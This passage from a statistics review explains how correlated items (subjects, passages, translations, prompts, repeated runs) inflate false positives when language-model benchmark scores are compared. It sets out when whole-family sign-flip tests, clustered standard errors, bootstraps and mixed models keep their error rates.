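Kotawala estimated the correlation relevant to the test from 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, an average of about 859 per subject. The estimates cover the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten of a public leaderboard. The table orders the pairs by how strongly the two models' right and wrong answers correlate. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier formula to Kotawala's design effects.

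| Ranks compared | Gap in points | Correlation between the two models' scores | Correlation of paired differences within a subject | Design effect | Predicted false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1.19 | 7% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 9% |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.0002 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 15% |
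| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.0029 | 3.52 | 30% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 56% |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 73% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 45% |

Models that answer alike can't differ much in their strengths. The predicted rate is at most 9% in the four pairs whose scores correlate at 0.90 or more, and at least 30% in the four pairs whose scores correlate below 0.6. This pattern rests on only nine pairs, and the three largest design effects all involve the fifth- or sixth-ranked model, so one or two unusual models could account for much of it.

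These small correlations raise the false positive rate because each subject has hundreds of questions. With ten questions per subject, even the largest correlation, 0.036, would give a false positive rate of only about 9%. Mandujano Reyes used a smaller sample of the same benchmark, with about 107 questions per subject. At that size, Kotawala's median correlation of 0.001 would give a rate of about 6% and the largest about 37%, compared with 15% and 73% on the full benchmark.

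Accounting for correlation among questions on the same subject can make a significant difference non-significant. The fifth-ranked model leads the sixth by 1.88 points, and McNemar's test on individual questions gives p = 0.00006. Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the design effect raises p to about 0.12. The 6.61-point gap between the fourth and fifth models remains significant after the same correction, at about 2.6 standard errors instead of about 15.

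Correlations estimated from only 14 subjects are imprecise, so Kotawala resampled the subjects to see how much the estimates varied. For the three pairs with the largest design effects, the resulting intervals correspond to false positive rates of 65% to 75%, 35% to 65%, and 30% to 53%. The excess false positives are therefore unlikely to come from one unusual subject, although the size of the excess is uncertain. When Kotawala instead assigned questions to 14 random groups, the correlation was close to zero, as expected.

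Kotawala also grouped questions by difficulty, which gave a median correlation of 0.019 and a maximum of 0.19. These values are poor evidence of false positives because Kotawala measured difficulty from the same ten models' answers, and because benchmark developers do not draw a few difficulty levels at random from a larger set.

The false positive rates in the table apply to claims that a model knows more in general, but not to claims about MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects. This is because the winner might change if the benchmark had more law and less physics.

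### Passages, templates and translations

Two questions on one passage, or two versions of one maths problem, probably have more in common than two random physics questions, so correlation estimates for whole subjects cannot be used for these smaller groups. Kotawala did not measure correlation within the smaller groups, and Miller measured it for passages and translations only in single models' scores, not in the differences between models.

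The formula gives the correlation at which false positives would become a problem. The table shows the correlation that would double the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

| Family | Items per family | Correlation of paired differences that gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An item and one near-duplicate | 2 | 0.42 |
| One programming problem in seven languages | 7 | 0.07 |
| One maths problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.05 |
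| Questions from one *DiagnosticIQ* rule | 45 | 0.010 |
| Variants of one GSM-Symbolic template | 50 | 0.009 |
| Questions in one MMLU-Pro subject | 859 | 0.0005 |

Near-duplicates that come in pairs can raise the false positive rate to about 17% at most, which would happen if both copies always gave the same paired difference (a design effect of 2). Such pairs could exist even if the average correlation within a subject is low. If every MMLU-Pro question had one near-duplicate and their paired differences had a correlation of 0.5, the average correlation over all pairs of questions in a subject would be only about 0.0006.

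*DiagnosticIQ* allows a rough estimate of how correlated the differences between two models are on questions from the same rule. For its top two models, a t-test on individual questions gave a p-value about a third as large as a t-test on rule averages. If the two p-values were 0.05 and 0.15, the design effect would be about 1.9 and the correlation about 0.02. If they were 0.01 and 0.03, the design effect would be about 1.4 and the correlation about 0.01. Design effects in this range would give a false positive rate between 10% and 15%. These figures are approximate because averaging by rule also changes how much weight each question gets. Still, they suggest that the design effect for the difference between these models is much smaller than the 10 or 40 for a single model's score.

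Programming benchmarks often pose the same problem in several languages. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 13 models in seven languages. Its pairwise tests resampled whole problems because a problem's results in different languages are correlated. On its 99 LeetCode problems, a model usually solved a problem in every language or in none. This result describes single models rather than the differences between them. If two models both fail a problem in all seven languages, for example, all seven paired differences are zero.

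Their speed comparisons are paired, since they compare two models' programs only on the same problem in the same language. The fastest model overall was claude-opus-5-5 in Python and PHP but gpt-6-astra in the other five languages. The false positive rate for a mean difference would reach about 46% if model differences were perfectly correlated across all seven languages, and would be about 12% if the correlation were 0.1.

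### Repeated runs

Wang provides paired measurements from repeated runs for all pairs of models on many benchmarks. Data noise is again the spread of the expected differences δᵢ across questions, and prediction noise is the random variation between runs. Wang estimates each δᵢ from the models' average scores over repeated answers.

With few answers per question, some prediction noise remains in the averages and looks like data noise. Wang estimates this leftover noise and subtracts it. On MATH500, with five answers per question, the estimated data noise was off by about 70% without the correction, and adding more questions did not reduce the error.

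Runs on the same question share only the expected difference between the models, so the run-to-run correlation of the paired differences equals data noise's share of the total variance. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance and the correlation was below 0.2. Treating eight runs per question as separate observations would give a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

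The correlation was much lower for two very similar models. Wang followed two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model, and tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, which gives a correlation of 1/37, or about 0.03. At that correlation, entering eight runs separately would give about 7% false positives, and entering 36 would give about 16%.

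The correlation depends on a model's settings as well as on the model. On CRUXEval, a set of questions about short programs, Wang varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The run-to-run correlation at 0.2 was therefore above 0.5, which would produce more than 36% false positives with eight separate runs.

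Wang also found that the total variance of a paired difference can be predicted from accuracy alone. For two models with similar accuracy p, it is close to p(1 − p), about half of what it would be if their answers were unrelated. But an analyst cannot use this rule to determine how strongly runs or items are correlated, since the CRUXEval totals were similar at both temperatures.

Correlations between runs of a single model tend to be far higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on the VerifyBench benchmark, the ratings correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Zhou and colleagues' median of 0.744 for programming problems falls in the same range. The tasks differ from Wang's, so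 the comparison is only rough.

Wang's figures also put an upper limit on the correlation between items in a family. Wang treats questions as independent and does not divide the data noise into a part shared by a family and a part specific to each item. But the shared part cannot exceed the whole, so with one run per item, the within-family correlation cannot exceed the data noise's share. The table shows the false positive rates at this limit for families of ten items.

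| Noise as measured on | Highest rate, one run per item | Highest rate, eight runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, typical pair of models | 24% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified, two training runs from one checkpoint | 8% | 23% |

These rates are upper limits, which would occur only if every difference in the models' strengths were shared across a whole family of items. They show that families are less of a problem for a team comparing two close versions of one model, at least with one run per item. The limit rises with family size. With 40 coding tasks from each repository and one run per task, it would be about 17% for the two related training runs.

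### One prompt for the whole benchmark

When every item in a benchmark uses the same prompt format, all the items belong to one family, so even a tiny shared effect matters. For example, a benchmark might have 2,365 items and paired differences with a variance of 0.25. If the gap between two models varied across reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the false positive rate for a claim about prompts in general would be about 10%.

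Li and Ni measured a much larger change on ARC-Easy. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two, a swing of 20.4 points. If paired differences had a variance of 0.25, the standard error from the choice of items would be only about one point.

A sign-flip test run in only one of these settings would probably show that one model is significantly better, but the p-value would not account for uncertainty about the setting. Averaged across the two settings, Qwen2-1.5B leads by 6.4 points, but the average hides the reversal.

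Adding the two examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 51 points, depending on which of the four wordings Li and Ni used. These drops are for a single model, but the gap between it and any model with steadier accuracy would change by a similar amount.

This pair is an extreme case. Li and Ni compared 15 open models, with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. In 221 of the 270 comparisons, the same model won clearly both with and without examples. The winner reversed in 16, and 15 of those were among the 44 comparisons involving Llama-3.2-3B. In the other reversal, Qwen2.5-0.5B led Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points without examples and trailed by 6.9 with two.

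Rewording the instructions rarely changed a clear winner. Li and Ni identified winners using two of the four wordings and checked them on the other two. The direction of the difference changed in 34 of 1,324 checks. When they held out orders of the answer options instead of wordings, it changed in 1 of 1,305. But these checks leave out close comparisons, in which a small shift is most likely to change the result. The models are also all small, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive to prompts.

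Some prompt effects are specific to single items and do little harm to the test. Li and Ni measured how reliably one prompt configuration captures the difficulty of individual items for a given model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at most 0.65 on ARC-Easy and at most 0.62 on the other three benchmarks, so many items that looked hard under one configuration looked easier under another. If such changes are independent from item to item, they add ordinary noise to the paired differences, which the sign flips account for. Averaging over several configurations reduces this noise. Rerunning the same prompt would not, because Li and Ni's scoring is deterministic.

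## Which tests keep their error rate when items come in families?

Flipping the signs of whole families keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% however strongly the items in a family depend on one another, provided that the families are independent and their totals are symmetric about zero. The test therefore doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between paired differences, which nobody has measured well on most benchmarks. Clustered standard errors and resampling of whole families also work when there are many families, but give too many false positives when there are few. For all of these methods, the number of families matters more than the number of items. For example, MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, so the sample size for a claim about subjects in general is 14.

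### One random sign for each family

Let S_g be the sum of the paired differences in family g, and let G be the number of families. The procedure is the same as for single items, except that the analyst tosses one coin per family and flips the sign of S_g if the coin lands on tails.

The test uses individual items only through these totals. Any dependence among a passage's questions has already affected its total, and flipping the total's sign does not change its size. The correlation can therefore differ from one pair of questions to the next. For example, a passage might have two questions that are near-copies, two on which the models always split, and six that are unrelated.

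Under the equal-behaviour null, swapping the models' names flips the sign of each family's total but leaves its distribution unchanged, so the total is symmetric about zero. The population null implies only that the totals average zero. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that sign-change tests are exact for independent, symmetric observations and often approximately valid in large samples without symmetry. The observations here are family totals, so a large sample means many families.

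Adding questions to each family does not make the totals symmetric. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is a guide to flipping whole clusters, the economists' word for families. Its usual justification for symmetry is that an estimate from a large cluster is nearly normal if the observations in it depend on one another only weakly. But if one model has an advantage on a whole passage, the average over many questions approaches that advantage instead of zero. The test then needs the advantages to be symmetric across passages. If one model wins most families narrowly and loses a few heavily, the false positive rate can be as high as in the earlier example with ten single items.

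Whole-family flipping is too conservative when the claim is only about the items in the benchmark. In an example with 20 families of ten items, one model has a 60% chance of success on every item in a family and the other has a 40% chance. Each model leads in ten families, so their average success rates are equal. Across reruns, the false positive rate is about 0.8% with one run per item and almost zero with eight.

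### Why five families are too few

With G families, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^G. A significant result at the 5% level therefore requires at least six families, as with separate datasets.

Confidence intervals have the same limit. Cai and colleagues build an interval by testing every candidate value for the true difference and keeping those the test does not reject. With five families, the test cannot reject any value, so the 95% interval contains every possible value.

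With six families, the same model must win all six. If the families' average differences are normally distributed, it has an 80% chance of doing so when its average lead is about 1.8 times their standard deviation. With seven families, the winner may lose one of the two families whose totals are closest to zero. A family whose total is exactly zero does not help, so six families with one tie are no better than five.

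When there are few families, the test should use every sign-flip pattern. If there are five families and the test uses 999 random draws instead, a model that wins all five will get a p-value of 0.05 or less about one time in twenty, purely because of luck in the draws.

Comparing many models raises the number of families needed. *APEX-Accounting* compared nine models, which makes 36 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value of at most 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. With the benchmark's ten companies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0020, so no pair could pass however large the lead. With eleven companies, a pair could pass.

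Economists use a closely related method called the wild cluster bootstrap, which multiplies all the residuals in a cluster by one random number. If that number is +1 or −1 and the hypothesis is that a mean is zero, the method amounts to whole-family flipping. But the p-value can differ, because *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) defines it as the share of bootstrap samples with a more extreme result than the real one. When one model wins every family, no sample is more extreme, so p is zero. If the models were equal, one of them would still win every family 6.25% of the time with five families and 12.5% of the time with four.

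The same paper recommends multipliers with six possible values when there are fewer than about 12 clusters. These multipliers allow many more distinct p-values, but they also change the sizes of the totals, so the exact guarantee for symmetric totals no longer applies.

### Families of different sizes

Whole-family flipping does not require families of equal size. Andreella and colleagues prove their large-sample result for blocks of any size, and Cai and colleagues allow the variance to differ between clusters. PALM, a brain-imaging program, is stricter. Its documentation page *Exchangeability blocks* says that blocks must be of equal size if the program rearranges them as wholes, although equal sizes are needed only for swapping blocks, not for reversing their signs.

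One very large family can still make the test weak. In the earlier benchmark of 100 items, nine families have 5 items each and one has 55. If most of the variation comes from family-wide advantages, the mean difference is as uncertain as it would be with about three equal families. Using family averages instead of totals would give all ten families equal weight, but it would test the average over passages instead of the average over questions. Cai and colleagues compromise by multiplying each family's average by the square root of its size, which in this example is equivalent to having about 7.6 equal families.

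Large-sample arguments can fail when a few families dominate. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the wild cluster bootstrap with random signs is inconsistent when some clusters are extremely large, so its reference distribution does not approach the right one as data accumulate. The exact guarantee still holds when the family totals are symmetric around zero, but an analyst who knows only that they average zero can no longer rely on a large sample to make the test valid.

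### Nested families

Benchmark questions can be grouped by passage, and those passages can come from the same book. An analyst who flips signs by passage assumes that passages from the same book are independent. If they are not, the test omits the covariances between them, just as item-level flipping omits the covariances within a passage.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) discusses this choice for standard errors. Clustering too finely generally leads to serious over-rejection, which gets worse as the sample grows while the number of clusters stays the same. Clustering too coarsely loses power and can also cause some over-rejection, especially with few clusters. Flipping the signs of whole coarse families avoids this over-rejection if the family totals are symmetric, but it still loses power and may leave too few sign patterns.

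MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb: cluster at the coarsest feasible level, or at whichever level gives the largest standard error. They consider the second safer when there are few coarse clusters, because standard errors from few clusters tend to be too small.

An analyst can also test for dependence between the finer families, but should not use the result to choose the level. With little data, the test can easily miss real dependence, and the analyst would then flip signs at too fine a level. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) therefore recommends its test as a robustness check after the analyst has chosen a level.

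For benchmarks, the unit to flip should depend on the claim. An analyst should flip by book to support a claim about reading books in general, but can flip by passage if the claim is only about the specific books tested.

### Dividing by a standard error

Cai and colleagues prove that dividing the mean by its standard error makes no difference when whole families are flipped, although it improves many other statistical tests. Reversing the sign of a family's total leaves its square unchanged, so the sum of squares is the same for every sign pattern. A pattern with a larger mean therefore always has a smaller standard error and a larger ratio, so the patterns keep their order and the p-value stays the same.

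The same algebra applies to item-level flipping with the ordinary standard error, so dividing by it does not fix that test. The test can be fixed by dividing the mean by a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within families. The analyst still flips items separately, but recalculates both the mean and the clustered standard error for each draw. With many families, the observed ratio and the flipped ratios both have nearly standard normal distributions, so the false positive rate is close to 5%.

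Ritzwoller and colleagues recommend this general approach of using a statistic whose large-sample distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on unknown features of the data. With such a statistic, the test is still exact whenever the signs of individual items are interchangeable, as they are under the equal-behaviour null.

Flipping items separately also gives far more sign patterns, so a small p-value is possible even with five families. With so few families, however, the method needs them to be similar in size and to have nearly normally distributed totals. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) considers a similar option for its bootstrap tests, using one random multiplier per observation even when the null hypothesis involves clusters, and suggests that this may sometimes perform better when there are few clusters.

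### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error estimates the uncertainty of the mean from the variation between families. Miller's formula for paired differences is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (S_g − m_g d̄)²],

where m_g is the number of items in family g, d̄ is the mean difference, and the sum runs over the families. Squaring a family's total deviation brings in the product of every pair of items in that family, so the formula includes their covariances without assuming that they are all equal. The analyst divides d̄ by SE and usually compares the result with 1.96.

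With few families, this test rejects too often for two reasons. First, the deviations are measured from the observed mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean does, so their squares average only (G − 1)/G of what they should. Second, the estimate is noisy, and the threshold of 1.96 isn't adjusted for this noise.

The table shows false positive rates calculated for equal families with normally distributed totals. The last column is for a t-test on family averages, which corrects both errors by dividing by G − 1 and using a higher threshold.

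| Families | Clustered standard error, threshold 1.96 | Whole-family flipping | Extra lead the t-test requires, compared with a threshold of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0% | 42% |
| 6 | 13% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 14 | 8% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 20 | 7% | 5.0% | 7% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.0% | 3% |

Cai and colleagues report a convention that fewer than 40 clusters is a small number. DROP, RACE-H and MGSM each have between 250 and 1,045 families, but *APEX-Accounting* has only 10 companies and MMLU-Pro only 14 subjects.

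The t-test can reach significance with five families, which whole-family flipping cannot, but it has to assume normality. Averaging many questions makes the run-to-run variation nearly normal, but it doesn't change the distribution of the family-wide advantages, and five families are too few to check whether that distribution is normal.

Clustered standard errors are less reliable when families differ in size. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) finds in simulations that false positive rates tend to move further from 5% as samples become more unbalanced. One reason is that a large family pulls the overall mean towards its own mean, which makes the family's deviation from the overall mean look small.

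The jackknife compensates by recalculating the mean with each family left out in turn. In the benchmark with one family of 55 items and nine of 5, it gives the large family's squared deviation about four times as much weight as the usual formula. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife version typically gives the most reliable tests, though it can reject too rarely.

### Resampling whole families

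The cluster bootstrap draws G families at random with replacement, keeps all the items in each, and recalculates the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The *evalci* library that Chandrahas describes includes this method, but the paired permutation test in its comparison function flips every item separately. For a reading benchmark, one function could therefore give an interval that accounts for shared passages while another gives a p-value that does not. Users can fix this by averaging each model's scores by passage and giving those averages to the comparison function, which then flips passages. This weights passages equally, however many questions each has.

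Rua and colleagues' *PerfArena* shows that the choice of resampling unit can change how many differences are significant. One of its two competitions has 10 programming problems in seven languages. When they resampled whole problems, 21 of 78 pairs of models differed significantly in speed, compared with 33 when they resampled each combination of problem and language separately.

Nobody knows how many of the 12 extra differences are false. Some are probably real, because ten problems give the whole-problem test little power. The test could not distinguish gpt-5.4-mini from gpt-6-astra in speed, even though their estimated chances of beating another model were 31% and 72%. gpt-5.4-mini solved only 24 of the 70 combinations. In the other competition, which had 99 problems, whole-problem resampling distinguished 42 pairs of models.

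Whole-problem resampling can also give too many false positives when there are few families. If the families are equal in size, the resampled means have the same spread as Miller's clustered standard error, so both methods are too optimistic. The error grows at strict thresholds. Rua and colleagues used Holm's correction for 78 pairs, which starts with a threshold of about 0.0006. If two equal models were compared on ten families, a normal approximation with the clustered standard error would give a p-value for the mean difference below that threshold about 1% of the time, roughly 16 times too often. This is only a rough guide to *PerfArena*, which tests differences in ranking strength instead of mean differences.

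### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that treats some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as random draws from a distribution. Mandujano Reyes's results for six AI models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions show why it matters more which random effects are included than how many.

With a random difficulty for each subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random difficulty for each question reduced it to 0.0130, the figure that nearly matched the paired tests. Both figures follow from the residual variance, which is whatever the regression leaves unexplained:

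SE = √(2 × residual variance / 1,497).

Adding a question term to the subject term lowered the residual variance from 0.1834 to 0.1265, because the question term accounts for the difficulty that all six models share, as subtraction does in a paired test. The formula does not use the estimated variance of the subject term, 0.0106.

To represent the dependence that causes false positives, the regression needs a separate random effect for every combination of model and subject. If that effect has variance τ² and the 14 subjects are equal in size, the squared standard error becomes

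2τ²/14 + 2 × residual variance / 1,497.

Suppose each model's accuracy in a subject typically differs from its overall pattern by 3.2 percentage points, so that τ² is 0.001. The standard error then rises from 0.0130 to about 0.0176, and a test that still uses the smaller value has a false positive rate of about 15%. Mandujano Reyes found three significant differences among the 15 pairs after Bonferroni correction of the paired tests. With the larger standard error, only one would remain significant under the normal approximation. The true value of τ² for these models is unknown.

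A shared difficulty term also assumes that a hard passage lowers every model's score by the same amount. MacKinnon and colleagues give the example of a classroom where a good teacher may help some students more than others, so subtracting the class average leaves some dependence behind. Similarly, if a hard passage lowers model B's accuracy by 20 points and model A's by 10, the paired differences for all questions on that passage shift by an average of 10 points.

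The right model can be difficult to fit. Mandujano Reyes warns that software may estimate a family variance of zero when clustering is weak, and then silently fit an ordinary regression. When Andreella and colleagues tried to fit a mixed model to 3,116 observations on 527 adopted children, the default fitting method did not converge. Flipping by child avoided the problem because that test allows effects to vary between children without a formula for how they vary.

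### Small benchmarks

Small benchmarks cause problems even when every item is independent. In *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent observations is nearly normally distributed. In each experiment, they simulated 80,000 datasets with known true values and counted how often the intervals contained those values.

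When two models answered the same 3 to 100 independent questions, the normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference were much too narrow on the smallest datasets. For example, if model A wins four of ten questions and ties the rest, the normal approximation gives p ≈ 0.014, while the sign-flip test gives 2/16 = 0.125. If the models tie on all ten, the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero.

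Another experiment measured one model's accuracy on simulated datasets ranging from 10 questions in 2 clusters to 300 questions in 60 clusters. Clustered standard errors gave intervals with the wrong coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Questions in the same cluster were strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average, similar to the 0.54 implied by Miller's figures for single models on DROP.

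The Bayesian method had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions it assumed. When they changed those distributions, it still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Their clustered model describes the accuracy of one AI model, so comparing two would require an extra term for any advantage one has across a whole family of items, like the term in a mixed model.

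Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. When items come in families, this threshold should apply to the number of families. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend analysing the subtasks of a large benchmark separately, which often splits it into several small datasets.

### Items crossed with prompts

Families sometimes overlap instead of nesting. If an analyst tests every item with every prompt wording, two paired differences can share an item or a wording, so any way of dividing the dataset into groups leaves some of the groups dependent on each other.

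For I items and P wordings, the variance of the mean difference is roughly

σ²_item/I + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_rest/(I × P),

where the three variances describe advantages specific to an item, advantages specific to a wording, and everything else. Averaging over wordings and flipping by item leaves out the prompt term. Averaging over items and flipping by wording leaves out the item term. Even requiring both tests to be significant can give a false positive rate of about 17%, because the larger of their two reference variances may be only half the true variance.

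Economists handle this with two-way clustering. They calculate one variance clustered by item and another clustered by wording, add them, and subtract the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice. The result is unreliable with only a few wordings, as any clustered standard error is with few clusters.

Narrowing the claim is often simpler. Rua and colleagues resample problems but keep the seven programming languages fixed, so their results apply to other problems in those languages. An analyst who wants to generalize over prompts can instead give each wording its own families of items and flip signs by wording, which requires at least six wordings.

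### Choosing a test

Whole-family flipping is a good default for claims about families outside the benchmark when the benchmark has ten or more families of similar size. With fewer than six families, every available test relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

| Method | Flipping unit | Main assumption | Fewest families | Cost in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level flipping | Item | Independent items with symmetric differences | No minimum | None |
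| Whole-family flipping | Family | Independent families with symmetric totals | 6 | High with 6 families, slight with hundreds |
| Item-level flipping of a clustered ratio | Item | Many families, or a few similar ones with nearly normal totals | No fixed minimum | Similar to the t-test |
| t-test on family averages | None | Independent families with nearly normal averages | 2 in principle | Needs a 31% larger lead with 6 families, 7% with 20 |
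| Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | None | Many independent families, none dominant | About 40 | Slight, but too many false positives with few families |
| Mixed model with a model-by-family term | None | Correct form for the random effects | Enough to estimate the family variance | Similar to the t-test if the model fits |

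## How can simulations on null data reveal the failure?

A simulation on null data can show that item-level sign-flipping gives too many false positives, but only if the data keep the dependence between items that causes them. An analyst runs the test on many datasets with no true difference between the models and counts the significant results, which should be about 5% of the total. Many ways of removing the true difference also remove the tendency of one model to win whole families of items, which makes the faulty test appear valid.

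Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, says that simulations on data like those from AI evaluations can verify a statistical method's calibration. Null data are similar enough for checking a sign-flip test if paired differences from the same family still tend to favour the same model. The table sorts the available kinds of null data by whether they preserve this tendency.

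| How the analyst makes null data | Can it reveal a failure of item-level flipping? | Can it reveal a failure of whole-family flipping? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the models' names on each item | No | No |
| Compare a model with itself | No | No |
| Simulate items that share only difficulty | No | No |
| Flip whole families in real data | Yes | No |
| Resample families from a large pool | Yes | Yes |
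| Train sibling models | Yes, if the siblings differ enough | Yes |
| Simulate a model-by-family effect | Yes | Yes, if the simulated effects are skewed |

### Swapping names item by item

Real results become null data if the analyst swaps the models' names at random on each item. Li and Ni did this with all the models on a benchmark at once, randomly reassigning each item's scores among the models. They kept each model's scores with and without solved examples together to preserve the dependence between those two settings. They made 200 such datasets for each of four benchmarks and recorded how often their method found at least one difference between two models.

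The method gave at least one false positive in 6.5% of the datasets for ARC-Easy, 6.0% for HellaSwag, 7.0% for MMLU and 5.0% for OpenBookQA. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, where "family" means a set of comparisons, not a family of items. The intended rate was 5%. With 200 datasets per benchmark, each figure has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so all four are consistent with 5%. The combined rate, 49 out of 800 or 6.1%, is also consistent with 5%.

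On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni compared 105 pairs of models in two settings. The 210 tests are correlated because each model appears in many of them. Their method sets a single threshold for all of these tests, and the check is good evidence for this part of the method because it shows that the threshold is about right for real scores.

The check can't show whether the items depend on one another. In the earlier example of two questions on one passage, the paired differences are either both +1 or both −1. If the analyst swaps the models' names separately on each question, each difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the other, and the design effect falls from 2 to 1. Li and Ni's guarantee assumes independent items, and their shuffling makes the items independent in the same way. Using the same shuffle for all the items in a family would preserve the dependence.

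Making null data by flipping item signs is a circular check of the item-level sign-flip test, because the flipped data are drawn at random from the same sign patterns the test uses. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, even if every item is a copy of one question, and a higher rate would indicate only a programming error. Li and Ni also flipped the signs for one pair of models at a time and found 7 false winners in 54,000 trials. The rate is so low because they used thresholds meant for many comparisons and required the same winner in both settings.

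Software tests have the same limit. Chandrahas compared the sign-flip test in the *evalci* library with a full enumeration of the sign patterns and checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 independent synthetic trials. These checks show that the code does the intended calculation, but not whether that calculation suits related items.

### Comparing a model with itself

Running the same model twice on a benchmark also provides null data. Kaplan (2026) used such data in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to check a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour after further training. The test material included 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model declines resources it doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question came in six paraphrases, while another 35 items, all harmful requests, had none.

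Kaplan took two independent samples from each of 40 combinations of model and settings, then calculated 95% intervals for the difference between the two samples by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. The interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight, and none for harmful requests, which is about what chance would produce.

Kaplan was right to resample whole questions, but this null test can't show that it was necessary. The test compares a model with itself, so the expected difference δᵢ is zero on every question and there is no model-by-family effect. The only remaining differences come from random variation between the two samples, which is independent between paraphrases if the model answers each one separately. Resampling the 180 paraphrases individually should therefore have passed the test too.

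*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for dependence of this kind within single models. Small open models answered the same questions 30 to 100 times, and Ali tested whether they tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together in the same pass through the benchmark. Ali found no such groups in 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed. In three other runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a random seed or the same randomly chosen solved examples, and groups appeared every time. The test could easily miss a small group, since it detected simulated dependence among nine questions at most a quarter of the time. But answers sampled separately with independent random numbers should be independent anyway.

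Comparing a model with itself is a useful check of the evaluation software. If 173 questions share a seed in each pass and their right-or-wrong scores correlate at 0.025, as in one of Ali's simulations, the design effect is 1 + 172 × 0.025 = 5.3. Item-level flipping would then find a significant difference between two passes of the same model about 39% of the time. Giving each answer its own seed fixes this, but it doesn't remove the correlation that arises when one model outperforms another on particular families of questions.

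### One model under two sets of prompts

Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using different prompts on the two sides. They randomly split the 16 combinations of wording and answer order into two halves of eight and compared the model's scores on one half with its scores on the other. They used the same split with and without solved examples. With 200 splits for each of 15 models on ARC-Easy and 11 models on each of the other benchmarks, they made 9,600 comparisons.

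| Benchmark | False winners when both settings must agree | False winners when the settings are pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| MMLU | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5.4% | 30.5% |
| All comparisons | 3.6% | 18.7% |

The 3.6% rate is not comparable to a nominal 5%, because Li and Ni kept the thresholds from their comparisons of many models. These were between 3.3 and 3.5 standard errors when they analysed the settings separately. If the items were independent and the prompts had no effect, a single comparison would pass such a threshold less than 0.1% of the time, so the observed rate is more than 30 times as high as expected.

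The excess comes from the prompts. If one wording makes every item easier, the half that contains it has an advantage across the whole benchmark. Li and Ni found more false winners for models whose accuracy varied more between configurations. They call the comparison a stress test outside their method's guarantee, which requires all models to answer the same prompts. A wording that helps both models equally cancels out in an ordinary comparison with shared prompts, so 18.7% does not estimate the error rate of such comparisons.

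This design wouldn't reveal a failure caused by passages either. A model that does well on legal passages does well on them on both sides of the split, so its advantage cancels unless the wording changes it.

### Simulations in which items share only their difficulty

Published simulations often give all models the same item difficulties but otherwise let them answer independently. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), a paper on model rankings, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Li and Ni simulated 2,000 null benchmarks with shared difficulty, and their method found at least one false difference in 4.3% of them.

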